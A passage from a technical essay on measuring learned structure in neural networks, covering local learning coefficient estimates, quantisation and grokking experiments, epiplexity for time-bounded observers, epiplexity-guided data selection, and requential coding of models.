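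The proof also requires that no outcome has a probability close to zero. Independence is a strong assumption for text, and Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window of tokens as a single data item.

The constant in the theorem may matter more than the rest for real networks. If the loss in a regular model rose four times as steeply in every direction, the region around the minimum would shrink by a factor of 2^d. Describing the weights would then take d more bits, but λ would stay the same. For a network with a billion weights, such differences could easily exceed λ log n at any realistic n.

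### Bits per weight

The volume law also leads to a rule for quantisation, which rounds every weight to a grid. If the grid has a spacing of h, each rounded network stands for a small cube of weights with a volume of h^d. To keep the loss within ε, the cube around w* must fit inside the region with volume V(ε). Its volume can therefore be at most about ε^λ, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A spacing of h requires log(1/h) bits per weight, so the smallest possible number is

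b = (λ/d) log(1/ε),

or λ log(1/ε) bits for the whole network.

This is a lower limit, because a cube can have the right volume and still not fit. In the strip from the table, d is 2 and λ is 1/2, so for ε = 1/65,536 the rule gives 4 bits per weight. But a square fits only if it is no wider than the strip, which takes about 8 bits per weight. Ordinary quantisation uses as many bits for the irrelevant weight as for the important one.

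### The estimator

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead draw random weights w near the trained weights w*, with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) |w − w*|²),

where L_n is the average loss on n training examples. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the draws favour a low loss, and γ controls how strongly they stay close to w*. The estimate is the average increase in loss, rescaled:

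λ̂ = nβ (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)).

This works because the amount each direction adds to the estimate depends on how the loss rises along it. If γ is negligible, a direction where the loss rises like the square of the distance adds 1/2, because the draws raise the loss along it by 1/(2nβ) on average. A direction where the loss rises like the fourth power adds 1/4, and one that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

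The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch, as in ordinary training, but also pulls the weights back towards w* and adds random noise. In theory β should be 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples. One also has to choose the step size, the number of steps and γ.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, where the true coefficient is known, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. Few other architectures allow such a test. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists the known cases and derives only an upper bound for a broader class of three-layer networks.

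The true local learning coefficient of ResNet18, an image classifier, is unknown, so Lau and colleagues compared estimates between training runs on CIFAR10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, although the training loss fell to zero in most runs. One would expect this pattern if the networks with higher estimates had memorised more.

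The pull towards w* lowers the estimate. For a quadratic loss, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, show that a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ)

instead of 1/2. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the values used for the Pythia experiments below, a direction with a curvature of 10 counts for half its full value, and flatter ones count for less. This may also explain why *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) found estimates below the theoretical values for polynomial regression. That paper's own explanation is that restricting the inputs makes the models more singular.

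### Quantising the Pythia networks

Urdshals and colleagues compared LLC estimates with compressibility in models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with many checkpoints saved during training. To quantise a network, they limited its weights to a range from −m to m, choosing m to keep the loss low, and rounded each weight to a grid of evenly spaced values. They then looked for the smallest number of grid intervals that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. An increase of 0.5 nats per token lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 39%.

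The LLC estimates came from four SGLD chains of 100 or 200 steps, with adaptive step sizes. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end GPU. Networks with higher LLC estimates needed finer grids, and the relationship was nearly linear over long stretches of training, with an R² of at least 0.98.

Urdshals and colleagues used only the checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000, because later training appeared unstable. They also dropped the last of these checkpoints for two small models on which the quantisation procedure failed. They then fitted the lines to only some of the remaining checkpoints, so the high R² applies to selected stretches of training.

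A more serious difficulty is that both quantities rise steadily during training in most of these models, which can by itself produce a high correlation. The required grid looks much the same when plotted against the training step instead of the LLC. A stronger test would compare networks of the same size, at the same stage of training, with different LLCs. The comparison by Manning-Coe and colleagues in the previous section came closer to this test and found no such relationship, but it did not use quantisation.

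The other compression methods gave mixed results. Networks with higher estimates also tolerated the removal of fewer components from their weight matrices, except that the curve for the largest model flattened late in training. Random noise proportional to each weight's size gave roughly the expected pattern, but noise of a fixed size did not. When Urdshals and colleagues removed attention heads, the loss curves were too irregular for a comparison.

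The estimates are also far too low to take literally, since they are in the hundreds for networks with up to billions of parameters. At a tolerance of 0.5, log(1/ε) is 1, so by the rule for quantisation a few hundred bits would be enough for an entire language model. The volume law concerns very small ε, so there is no reason to expect it to hold at 0.5. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values and sensitivity to the settings among the main problems of the method, and they compare estimates only within one model's training run.

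### Precision and sophistication

λ log n is the length of the first part of a two-part code, so it resembles the complexity of a minimal sufficient statistic. The resemblance is close for a biased coin. The only parameter is the bias, so λ is 1/2, and λ log n is about 10 bits for a million tosses. Ten bits can specify the bias to within about a thousandth, which is roughly the precision that a million tosses allow.

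But if the bias is exactly one tenth, a short program can specify it, so sophistication is lower. The LLC is still 1/2, because the code assigns lengths by volume and gives one tenth no shorter a description than similar values. The LLC is also 1/2 for a fair coin, whose tosses contain no structure. In a regular model, λ is d/2 whatever the data are. In a neural network, λ can reflect the data only because networks are singular.

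A low LLC also may not indicate a short description. *Simple versus short* discusses networks that correct their own errors. If one layer writes too much of some quantity, a later layer can reduce its own output to compensate. Many nearby settings of the weights then give almost the same loss, which lowers the LLC, even though the correction mechanism makes the network more complicated.

λ describes only how the volume shrinks, so it can rank two solutions differently from the volume itself. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) therefore measures the volume at a fixed tolerance. This approach makes unrelated networks easier to compare, works at weights that are not a minimum of the loss, and keeps the constant c, which matters for a network's description length.

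### Memorised noise in the estimate

In the theorem, λ is determined by the architecture and the true distribution, so it is the same for every network of that architecture trained on data from that distribution. The local version is defined for a single solution, using the expected loss on new data at nearby parameters. The estimator uses the training loss instead, which makes a large difference when the network has memorised noise.

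A network that has memorised random labels is far from a minimum of the loss on new data, so the theory does not define an LLC for it. But it is close to a minimum of the training loss, and small changes to its weights spoil the memorised answers, so an LLC estimate from the training data should be high.

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) confirmed this experimentally in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, which compared networks that had learned addition modulo p with networks that had memorised a random operation on p numbers. For addition, the estimated coefficient was close to 8p. For the random operation, it grew roughly with the square of p. Up to p = 25, it nearly matched the number of memorised answers, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. At p = 25, these formulas give 200 for addition and 500 for the random operation. Above p = 25, the quadratic fit became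 worse, probably because the networks were too small to memorise every answer.

The LLC estimate rises and falls during grokking, like the compressed file sizes in the previous section. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks with squared activations on addition modulo 53 in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimate rose and then fell as the networks generalised, even though it used only training data. The average curvature of the loss followed the same pattern at first, but it started to rise again once the networks had generalised, while the LLC estimate kept falling, so the two do not measure the same thing.

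A reader of Panickssery and Vaintrob's report doubted that the LLC marked the start of generalisation in their experiments, since a falling training loss could explain the change in the LLC. That explanation is less likely for the fall in the LLC that Cullen and colleagues observed, because training accuracy was already near its maximum. It is still possible, since the loss can keep falling after every answer is correct.

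Cullen and colleagues explain the fall as a move from a region with a high LLC to one with a low LLC, but their formulas do not predict a fall for this network. With p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the formula for a memorising network gives between about 2,800 and 27,000. The formula for a typical generalising network, ½K(3p−1) with K hidden units, gives about 81,000. The two results are not really comparable, because only the first formula treats the hidden layer's weights as fixed. The second would give less than 27,000 if the network effectively used fewer than about 344 distinct units. But in the experiments the final estimate grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, which suggests that wider networks do use more of them.

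The estimate usually rises as a language model learns, as it did for most of the Pythia models. Lau and colleagues cite work by Hoogland and colleagues in which changes in the LLC marked the stage when small language models learned to use patterns from earlier in their context. The estimate can therefore help locate a change in what a network is doing. But it can rise either because the network has acquired new structure or because it has memorised noise, and it can fall when a rule replaces memorised answers.

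### Reliability in large networks

Estimates that agree with theory for deep linear networks may still be poor for language models. Ji and colleagues tested the sampler on Pythia-1B, using strings of nested brackets in which the network has to predict the correct closing bracket. They applied it to the whole network and to five of its components at four stages of training, for a total of 24 cases. With standard settings, the sampler moved the weights by about three times their typical size, and none of its chains ended in the region where the network's predictions were nearly unchanged.

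The estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, although a true λ is never negative. The trained weights were not at a minimum for this task, and the sampler's gradient steps improved the network's performance on the brackets. The estimator subtracts the loss at the starting point, so any improvement makes the result negative. Keeping the weights close enough to w* to preserve the predictions required a γ of about 700,000 instead of 100. At that strength, the pull towards w* overwhelmed the loss and almost entirely determined the draws.

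Urdshals and colleagues used different settings, adaptive step sizes and the kind of text Pythia was trained on, so their estimates may be better. The findings still weaken the argument that a smooth LLC curve must reflect the geometry near the trained weights.

Ji and colleagues then measured the curvature of the loss within the region where predictions are preserved, and used it to calculate the estimate a perfect sampler would give at different temperatures. The estimate grew about 16-fold as the inverse temperature increased 100-fold, because the curvatures ranged from steep to almost flat without a gap. If the network had a definite number of important directions, the estimate would have levelled off. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) gives a theoretical account in which temperature acts as a resolution setting. On either view, an LLC estimate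 for a large language model is meaningful only together with the temperature used.

The estimates still contain some information about what the network uses. For each of Pythia-1B's 144 components, Ji and colleagues compared the LLC estimate from a more careful sampler with the effect of removing that component's output. The rank correlation was 0.64 on the artificial bracket strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

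Other recent work tries to make the estimates more stable. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) deals with errors from noisy loss measurements and from not knowing the true minimum. Its controlled tests use the simple losses u² and u²v², whose coefficients are known. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejects sampler settings if the loss spikes or keeps drifting, or if separate chains settle at different values. It leaves open how best to choose the settings. A sampler that passes these checks is stable, but it may still be too far from the trained weights.

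### Results on the five checks

The LLC should be low for repeating data, because continuing 010101 places few constraints on the weights. It fails the second check, on random data, when it is estimated from the training loss, as shown by its quadratic growth for memorised operations. It also fails the third check, because a network that has learned addition can have a lower LLC than one that has memorised a random table of the same size.

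Using new examples in the estimator would not fully solve this. A network that has memorised random labels is overconfident on new examples, so random changes to its weights would probably lower its loss on them. The estimate would then be negative, which would distinguish the network from one that has learned a rule but would not be a valid LLC.

In theory, λ does better than a parameter count on the fourth check, because redundant weights add nothing to it. The experiments are less consistent. Panickssery and Vaintrob found only slightly higher estimates in networks with more than three times as many parameters, while Cullen and colleagues found that estimates grew in proportion to width. Subtracting the loss at w* removes the effect of unpredictable data, as long as the network has not memorised the data.

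The LLC estimate passes the fifth check in principle, because it describes the region around one set of weights. The ResNet18 results show that it can differ between networks with the same architecture, data and training loss. Comparing two networks requires the same examples and sampler settings for both, and even then the settings may suit one better than the other.

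## Epiplexity, or structure for an observer with limited computing time

AlphaZero's chess network has tens of millions of parameters, but a short learning program and the rules of chess, which take only a few hundred bytes, are enough to reproduce it. As the section on sophistication explained, this means its weights contain almost no information if computing time is unlimited. However, reproducing them takes thousands of hours on TPUs, Google's chips for training networks. An equally simple program could find perfect play by checking every possible continuation of the game, although the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the board.

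Someone with a laptop can't run either program to the end. To play well, they would need a description of what AlphaZero learned, such as which openings work and how much each piece is worth in different positions. Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity in January 2026 to measure this kind of information. It is the length of the program that gives the shortest two-part code among programs that run within a time limit.

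The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives mathematics as another example. A short program can try all possible texts in order and list every theorem that the proof checker Lean accepts. When time is limited, a better program would be longer and contain the mathematics that proofs use most often.

### The definition

Let X be a random dataset of n bits. Consider all programs P that can, within T steps, both calculate the probability of any given dataset and draw a dataset at random. Let P* be the one that minimizes

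|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

with ties going to the shortest program. The first term is the program's length, and the second is its expected code length for the data. The epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy of X are then

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)].

The expectation E averages over all the datasets the source could have produced, which keeps memorised noise out of the model. For example, a very short program that gives each of ten classes a probability of one tenth needs about 166,000 bits to encode 50,000 random labels. Another program could store the labels from one particular draw in a table of 166,000 bits, but the table doesn't help encode any other draw, so the expected total is at least twice as long. For a single string, the two descriptions would have been about equally long, as they were for the coin-flip string in the first section.

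This works only if the data vary. If the source produced the same random labels every time, the program with the table would again do as well as the uniform one, up to a constant. Arbitrary information that recurs in all data from a source also counts as structure, as a date of birth did when we applied the checks to loss curves.

Finzi and colleagues show that adding a time limit directly to sophistication would make it constant for all strings. The cause is the time-limited universal program, on which Bloem and colleagues based their underfitting objection. Epiplexity avoids this problem because its programs must also calculate probabilities. Calculating the probability that the universal program prints x from random input would require running it on exponentially many inputs. If T were long enough for that, the objection would apply again.

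A longer time limit never increases the total S_T + H_T, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one, but epiplexity (S_T) alone can rise or fall. For a collection of AlphaZero's games, it should fall sharply once the limit is long enough for a program to repeat AlphaZero's training.

### Pseudorandom data

A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. No efficient program can tell its output from coin flips, except with a negligible advantage ε. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Since the seed determines the output, the Shannon entropy is at most k, and the Kolmogorov complexity is also small. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any polynomial time limit

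H_T > n − 2 − nε and S_T ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. Under a time limit, a million bits of output from a 256-bit seed therefore count as about a million bits of noise with almost no structure.

To see why, suppose that an efficient program gave typical outputs a probability 2^t times higher than coin flips would. At most 2^(n−t) strings can have a probability that high, so a truly random string has a chance of at most 2^−t of being one of them. Checking a string's probability would then be a test for pseudorandom output, and no such test exists. Summing over all t shows that the program can save only about one bit on average. This bounds the epiplexity, because the uniform distribution gives a total of at most n + c bits and the noise takes up nearly all of them.

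Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, proves a related result about what a learner ends up believing. Let D be the distribution of the generator's output and U the uniform distribution, and suppose that training produces a distribution μ that meets three conditions:

- An efficient program can calculate its probabilities, with the help of stored information such as a network's weights.
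- It never gives a string a probability below 2^(−n^k), for some fixed k. The output layer of a language model normally guarantees this.
- It fits D at least as well as U does.

Then μ is almost identical to U, in that the divergence KL(U‖μ) is negligible. In the example with the 256-bit seed, the learner ends up close to U even though D is 999,744 bits away from U.

The proof uses log 1/μ(x) − n, the number of extra bits needed to encode x with μ rather than a uniform code. Its average over D is at most zero, by the third condition. Its average over U is KL(U‖μ), which is never negative. An efficient program can calculate this number, so the two averages must be nearly equal; otherwise the program could distinguish pseudorandom strings from uniform ones. Both averages are therefore close to zero.

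The third condition excludes a network that has memorised its training examples and makes confident but wrong predictions on new ones. Fortnow's theorem therefore shows that any efficient learner that does at least as well as the uniform distribution on pseudorandom data must end up with that distribution, but it doesn't show that training leads there.

### How much epiplexity can be proved

We also need to know that some data have high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, there are datasets of n bits whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n. The proof uses a family of pseudorandom functions, in which a secret key of m bits selects each function:

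1. For each key, define a source that picks a random x of m bits and outputs x together with the function's value at x. The output has about 5m bits.
2. A program that contains the key can work out the function's value from x. Its two-part code takes about 2m bits, half for the key and half for x.
3. Any one program can do that well for only a negligible share of keys. Otherwise it would distinguish the pseudorandom functions from truly random ones.
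4. There are only about 2m programs of at most log m bits, so even together they do well for only a negligible share of keys. For some key, the best program must be longer than log m bits.

For a trillion bits of data, log n is only about 40 bits. The true epiplexity of such a source could be as high as the length of the key, but the proof doesn't show whether it is, and it doesn't identify a suitable key. The only improvement over the situation for sophistication is that the data come from an efficient source. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic growth is far below what they estimate for natural data, so their case for high epiplexity in text depends on experiments.

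The proof also shows that the quantity defined can differ from what an experiment would measure. A network trained on data from this source would learn nothing about the function, since finding the key from examples would break the cipher. Its loss would stay flat, and an estimate based on training would be close to zero. The definition limits how long the program runs, but not how long it takes to find the program. Fortnow similarly points out that an efficient learner cannot always find the best-fitting distribution, even when that distribution is easy to compute.

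### Estimates from trained networks

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use transformers. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and applying it to a dataset takes 2N per token. Both count towards the time limit, because their program replays the training before it decodes the data. They train networks of many sizes and find the shortest total code for each time limit. They calculate the length of the model from either the area under the loss curve or a requential code, which the next section explains. The area usually gives a length several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

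One set of experiments used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule, one of 256 possible, sets each cell's new value based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. The networks received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The rule and the starting row determine that later row, so its conditional Shannon entropy given both is zero for every rule.

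| Rule | Behaviour | Loss during training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Falls almost at once | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Does not fall | Low | High |
| 54 | Complex patterns that move and collide | Falls slowly and keeps falling | High | Medium |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's old value, so after 48 steps the pattern is the same but shifted 48 places. The ranking matches how most people would order these three cases by structure.

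The time limit alone does not explain this ranking. A short program can apply rule 30 or rule 54 for 48 steps with only about 3,000 cell updates per example. By a rough count, even the smallest network in the experiment does more than a hundred times as much arithmetic. So under the definition, both rules should have very little epiplexity and no time-bounded entropy at these limits. The experiment measured how much structure transformers learn when they have to produce the final row directly. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture and learning algorithm among their sources of error and expect such errors to be too small to reverse a clear ranking, but for the automata, the choice of architecture and task seems to determine the result.

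Another experiment with rule 54 supports this reading. Some networks predicted only the final row, this time after 64 steps. Others also had to write out every fourth row, and these extra rows counted towards both the time and the code length. When the computation limit was low, direct prediction gave the shorter total code, and its epiplexity rose as the limit increased. Past a certain limit, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and both the total code length and the epiplexity dropped.

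These networks had probably learned the rule itself and applied it repeatedly. The direct networks had to find shortcuts, such as recognising moving patterns and predicting what happens when they collide, and a list of shortcuts takes longer to describe than the rule. Finzi and colleagues did not look inside the networks to confirm this. They regard the drop as unusual and expect more computation to reveal more structure in natural data, because simulating the physics behind a photograph or a text would take more computation than any realistic limit allows.

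### Networks that need more than the source

A program that predicts data can also need more structure than the program that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues compare this with a detective story. The writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader trying to predict the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues.

The researchers tested this with random sequences drawn from an alphabet of eight symbols, in which the current symbol determines the probabilities for the next. Each sequence of 512 symbols came with its own table of these probabilities, and the researchers hid part of the table from the network. A network that sees the full table only has to look up the right entry, while one that sees none of it has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence so far. Epiplexity was highest when part of the table was visible, because the network then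 had to do both. The network's final loss matched the theoretical optimum for combining the two methods, although the program that generated the data only looked up entries.

A harder version used four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The loss eventually settled at one bit per hidden cell, as expected. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, which suggests that the networks were in effect testing every possibility. Epiplexity rose as more cells were hidden.

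### Chess games in two orders

The order in which one describes two things hardly affects their Shannon entropy or Kolmogorov complexity, but it matters when computing time is limited. For example, it is easy to compute the product of two large primes once they are given, but much harder to predict the primes from the product. Finzi and colleagues prove that for one-way functions that permute the n-bit strings, the harder order has a higher time-bounded entropy, by more than any fixed multiple of log n.

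To test the effect on real data, they trained networks with 1 million to 160 million parameters on 5 billion characters of chess games from the website Lichess. One version of the data listed each game's moves and then its final position, and the other put the final position first. Working out the position from the moves only requires applying them in order, while guessing the moves from the position requires some idea of how such positions arise. With enough computation, putting the position first led to higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. With little computation the difference disappeared, probably because the networks learned only surface statistics that both versions share.

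The researchers then trained 10-million-parameter networks of both kinds on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two kinds were about equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles, but the ones that had seen the position first were significantly better at sorting positions into nine classes by how much one side was ahead.

The format may explain part of this advantage. The sorting task gives the network a position and requires an answer, and only one kind of network had been trained to predict what follows a position at the start of the text. But the puzzles were written as sequences of moves, which should have suited the other kind, and it gained no advantage there. The results are consistent with the idea that higher epiplexity helps with new tasks, but a comparison of two formats can't establish it.

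### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text (OpenWebText), chess games and small images (CIFAR-5M), with a limit of 6 × 10^18 operations. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images had the most total information, but more than 99% of it was noise, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. In all three datasets, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information. Finzi and colleagues suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on text prepares networks for a wider range of tasks than training on images.

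The ranking depends on what counts as a token. A token was a single character for text and chess, and one greyscale pixel, read row by row, for images. Five billion pixels make up about 4.9 million 32-by-32 images. A pixel and a letter are not necessarily equivalent amounts of data, and a transformer that reads an image as a single line of pixels may miss structure that another architecture would find.

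### From a scaling law to a number of bits

Scaling laws make it possible to estimate epiplexity for datasets far larger than those in the experiments. Recall the form

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Suppose we want to encode a dataset of M tokens. The area under the loss curve gives the length of the model as about B·D^(1−b)·b/(1−b), so the total code length is

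B·D^(1−b)·b/(1−b) + M·(L₀ + A/N^a + B/D^b).

With unlimited computation the network can be as large as we like, so the term with N vanishes. The derivative of the rest with respect to D is

b·B·(D − M)/D^(b+1),

which is zero when D = M. Up to that point, another training token saves more on the data than it adds to the model, and beyond it the reverse is true. The best network therefore trains on as many tokens as the dataset contains, and the epiplexity is

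S = B·M^(1−b)·b/(1−b).

For text, Finzi and colleagues use the constants b = 0.285, B ≈ 411 and L₀ = 1.69 nats from Hoffmann and colleagues. For a trillion tokens, M^(1−b) is about 380 million, and S is about 62 billion nats, or 90 billion bits (roughly 11 gigabytes). The time-bounded entropy is about 2.7 trillion bits.

The table gives the same calculation for a trillion tokens of other data, using the constants that Finzi and colleagues adapted from earlier work on images and video. "Learned codes" means that another network first replaced small patches with entries from a fixed list.

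| Data | b | B | Epiplexity (billion bits) | Share of total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 411 | 90 | 3.3% |
| Images, 32 × 32 learned codes | 0.560 | 39,700 | 14 | 0.3% |
| Video, 16 × 16 × 16 learned codes | 0.718 | 842,000 | 7.5 | 0.4% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.399 | 323 | 5 | 0.2% |

Text has by far the most structure per token, mainly because its loss falls so slowly that the networks are still learning after a trillion tokens. Ten times more text would raise epiplexity about fivefold. Finzi and colleagues derive that when computation is scarce instead, epiplexity grows roughly as T^0.19 for similar constants, so ten times more computation raises it by about half.

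These figures are useful for comparisons, but they are not bounds. They use the area under the loss curve, which isn't the length of an actual code, and they assume that the power law still holds for networks of unlimited size. Changing how the images were encoded nearly tripled the images' score. "Unlimited computation" here means ever larger networks of the same type, not all possible programs, some of which might be much shorter.

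### Choosing training data by epiplexity

Epiplexity measures how much structure there is, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues say this, but they also expect networks that have learned more structure to tend to do better on unfamiliar tasks, because they have more to reuse.

In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) call this expectation "largely untested" and try to test it. Two of them also worked on the original paper, so their results are not independent support. The team trained separate networks on the five largest parts of the Pile, a collection of texts for training language models, and tested each network on seven tasks without further training. Epiplexity correlated with average accuracy at 0.88, while the overall size of the weights did not correlate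 with accuracy.

Five data points are very few. Ordinary web pages came first on both measures, and scientific papers and computer code came last. The tests included many questions about everyday situations, so web pages may have helped because they were relevant to those questions, regardless of their epiplexity.

Their method EpiSelect chooses a mixture of data during training. At regular intervals, it fits a scaling law to the loss on each part of the collection and predicts how much another token would increase the area under the loss curve. If a further token lowers the current loss slightly, the area grows by that amount for each of the n tokens seen so far. For a single source with loss L = L₀ + B/n^b, the gain is therefore

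−n · dL/dn = b·(L − L₀).

EpiSelect favours sources where much learnable loss remains and where the loss responds strongly to more data. It therefore doesn't favour repetitive text, which soon has no learnable loss left, or noise, which has none to begin with. The full version also estimates how much training on one source helps with the others.

Su and colleagues compared EpiSelect with ordinary sampling and with ADO, an earlier method that prefers sources whose loss is falling quickly. Finzi and colleagues had already found that ADO happens to select data with higher epiplexity. The networks trained on about 15 billion tokens from 30 sources. The table shows their average accuracy on ten tasks, in per cent, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

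| Parameters | Ordinary sampling | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 38.7 ± 0.5 | 39.4 ± 0.2 | 39.5 ± 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 42.2 ± 0.2 | 42.8 ± 0.2 | 43.3 ± 0.1 |

EpiSelect was no better than ADO for the smaller networks and half a point better for the larger ones. Even the larger networks are small by current standards, and Su and colleagues leave open whether the method works at larger scales. They also have no proof that maximizing their step-by-step estimate maximizes epiplexity itself.

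In a second experiment, they used the same idea to train a text generator. The generator was rewarded when its text lowered another network's loss on all the text generated so far. Rewarding predictable text instead made the generator repeat itself, and rewarding progress on the latest batch alone made its text more like noise. The epiplexity reward avoided both problems. After fine-tuning, the second network scored 76.7 on a set of language tasks, compared with 73.9 without the generated text. But text from an untrained copy of the generator gave 76.0, so most of the gain did not come from the reward.

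### Epiplexity on the five checks

Repeating data score low, both in theory and in the experiments. Random data also score low, because the definition averages over fresh draws and the shortest code uses a program that memorises nothing. Finzi and colleagues mostly trained on each example only once, which gives networks little chance to memorise. Su and colleagues avoided small sources because the area estimate assumes that each token is new, which is not true when training repeats the data. A fair test of the second check would be to train networks on random data until they had memorised them, then search for the shortest code for new data, which should reject the memorising networks.

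Epiplexity passes the third check for the automata, where rule 54 scored above both the periodic rule and the chaotic one. It also does well on the fourth, since images had the most total information but the lowest score, and the score calculated from scaling laws approaches a limit as networks grow. Epiplexity still depends on dataset size and the time limit, so a reported value means little without both.

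Epiplexity fails the fifth check by design. It is a property of a data source and a time limit, so two networks trained on the same data share the same value even if one learned much less. The search for the shortest code also produces a description length for each network it considers, and that length can measure the network itself if the code can rebuild the network.

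## Requential coding of language and image models

The area under a loss curve estimates how much a network has learned, but it can't be used to rebuild the network. Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2026, produces a code from which the network can be rebuilt. A prequential code has to transmit every training example exactly, including the noise. Yet two networks trained on different random batches of web text usually end up about equally good, so sending any batch from the right distribution should be enough. Qiu and colleagues get most of that batch from the network itself.

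### Sending any sample instead of a particular one

Requential coding relies on relative entropy coding, also called channel simulation or reverse channel coding, according to *Accelerating Diffusion Sampling via Speculative Draft Trees* (2026). The sender knows two distributions, P and Q, while the receiver knows only P. The receiver needs a random draw from Q, but it doesn't matter which one. Both sides use a shared random seed to generate the same numbered list of draws from P. The sender picks one by a rule that makes the chosen item a draw from Q, and transmits only its number.

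Suppose P gives equal probability to 256 short texts, and Q gives equal probability to 64 of them. The sender goes down the list and accepts the first text that is among the 64, which takes four tries on average. Sending a particular text chosen in advance would take 8 bits with a code based on P, or 6 bits with one based on Q. Sending the accepted text's position in the list takes only about 2 bits, plus a small overhead. The 2 bits are the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P) = log₂(256/64).

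When Q is not uniform, the sender can accept each draw with a probability proportional to Q(x)/P(x). More refined rules bring the code length closer to the KL divergence, and no rule can go below it on average. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) derives a slightly tighter lower bound, at most log(KL + 1) + 1 bits above the divergence.

### A student and a teacher

Requential coding repeats this at every training step. The network being described is called the student, and the sender uses a second network, the teacher, to help choose the student's training data.

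1. The sender and receiver agree on the student's architecture, starting weights, training procedure and batch size, and on a random seed.
2. The student's predictions define a numbered list of possible training batches, which both sides can generate.
3. The sender trains the teacher on real data, so that it stays slightly ahead of the student. Using relative entropy coding, the sender picks a batch that counts as a draw from the teacher and transmits its number.
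4. The receiver regenerates that batch, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.
5. They return to step 2 with the updated student.

The receiver never needs the teacher. If P_t and Q_t are the student's and teacher's distributions over whole batches at step t, the expected code length is at most the sum over all steps of

KL(Q_t‖P_t) + 2 log(1 + KL(Q_t‖P_t)) + 5.21.

The logarithmic term is there because the receiver doesn't know the divergence, so the sender needs a code that works for whole numbers of any size. For a batch of 1,000 texts like those in the example, the divergence is 2,000 bits and the other two terms add about 27 bits.

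If real data followed the teacher's distribution, a prequential code for such a batch would take 8,000 bits, of which 6,000 are the entropy of the data and 2,000 come from the student's imperfect predictions. Once the student matched the teacher, every further batch would still take 6,000 bits in the prequential code, but at most 5.21 bits in the requential code. The formula therefore doesn't directly include the entropy of the data. It doesn't directly include the number of parameters either, because the receiver obtains the weights by training. Both can still matter indirectly, since they affect how closely the student follows the teacher.

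Keeping the teacher only slightly ahead of the student also shortens the code. Finzi and colleagues show that the area under the loss curve approximates the length of a requential code whose teacher predicts the data perfectly from the start, so that every step adds the full remaining gap to the code length. When teacher and student differ only slightly, the divergence between them grows with the square of the difference, so a teacher half as far ahead adds about a quarter as many bits per step. This helps explain why the area is usually several times larger than the requential code length.

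Qiu and colleagues keep the gap between teacher and student small in two ways. They draw the student's data from a running average of recent teachers, which removes some of the random variation in training. They also reset the teacher to a copy of the student at steps 100, 150, 225 and so on. After each reset, the student is paused while the teacher trains on real data until it regains its previous loss, by which point it is usually closer to the student than it was before the reset. This retraining uses extra real data but does not lengthen the code. A better sequence of teachers could shorten the code further, so the reported lengths are upper bounds.

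### Measuring the code without sending it

The sender would have to search through about 2^2000 candidates to send a batch with a divergence of 2,000 bits. Splitting batches into smaller pieces makes the search faster but adds overhead for each piece. Probably no general method avoids this problem. *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (Flamich and Wells, 2024) constructs distributions for which the running time of any approximate method grows faster than every polynomial in the logarithm of the largest ratio Q(x)/P(x).

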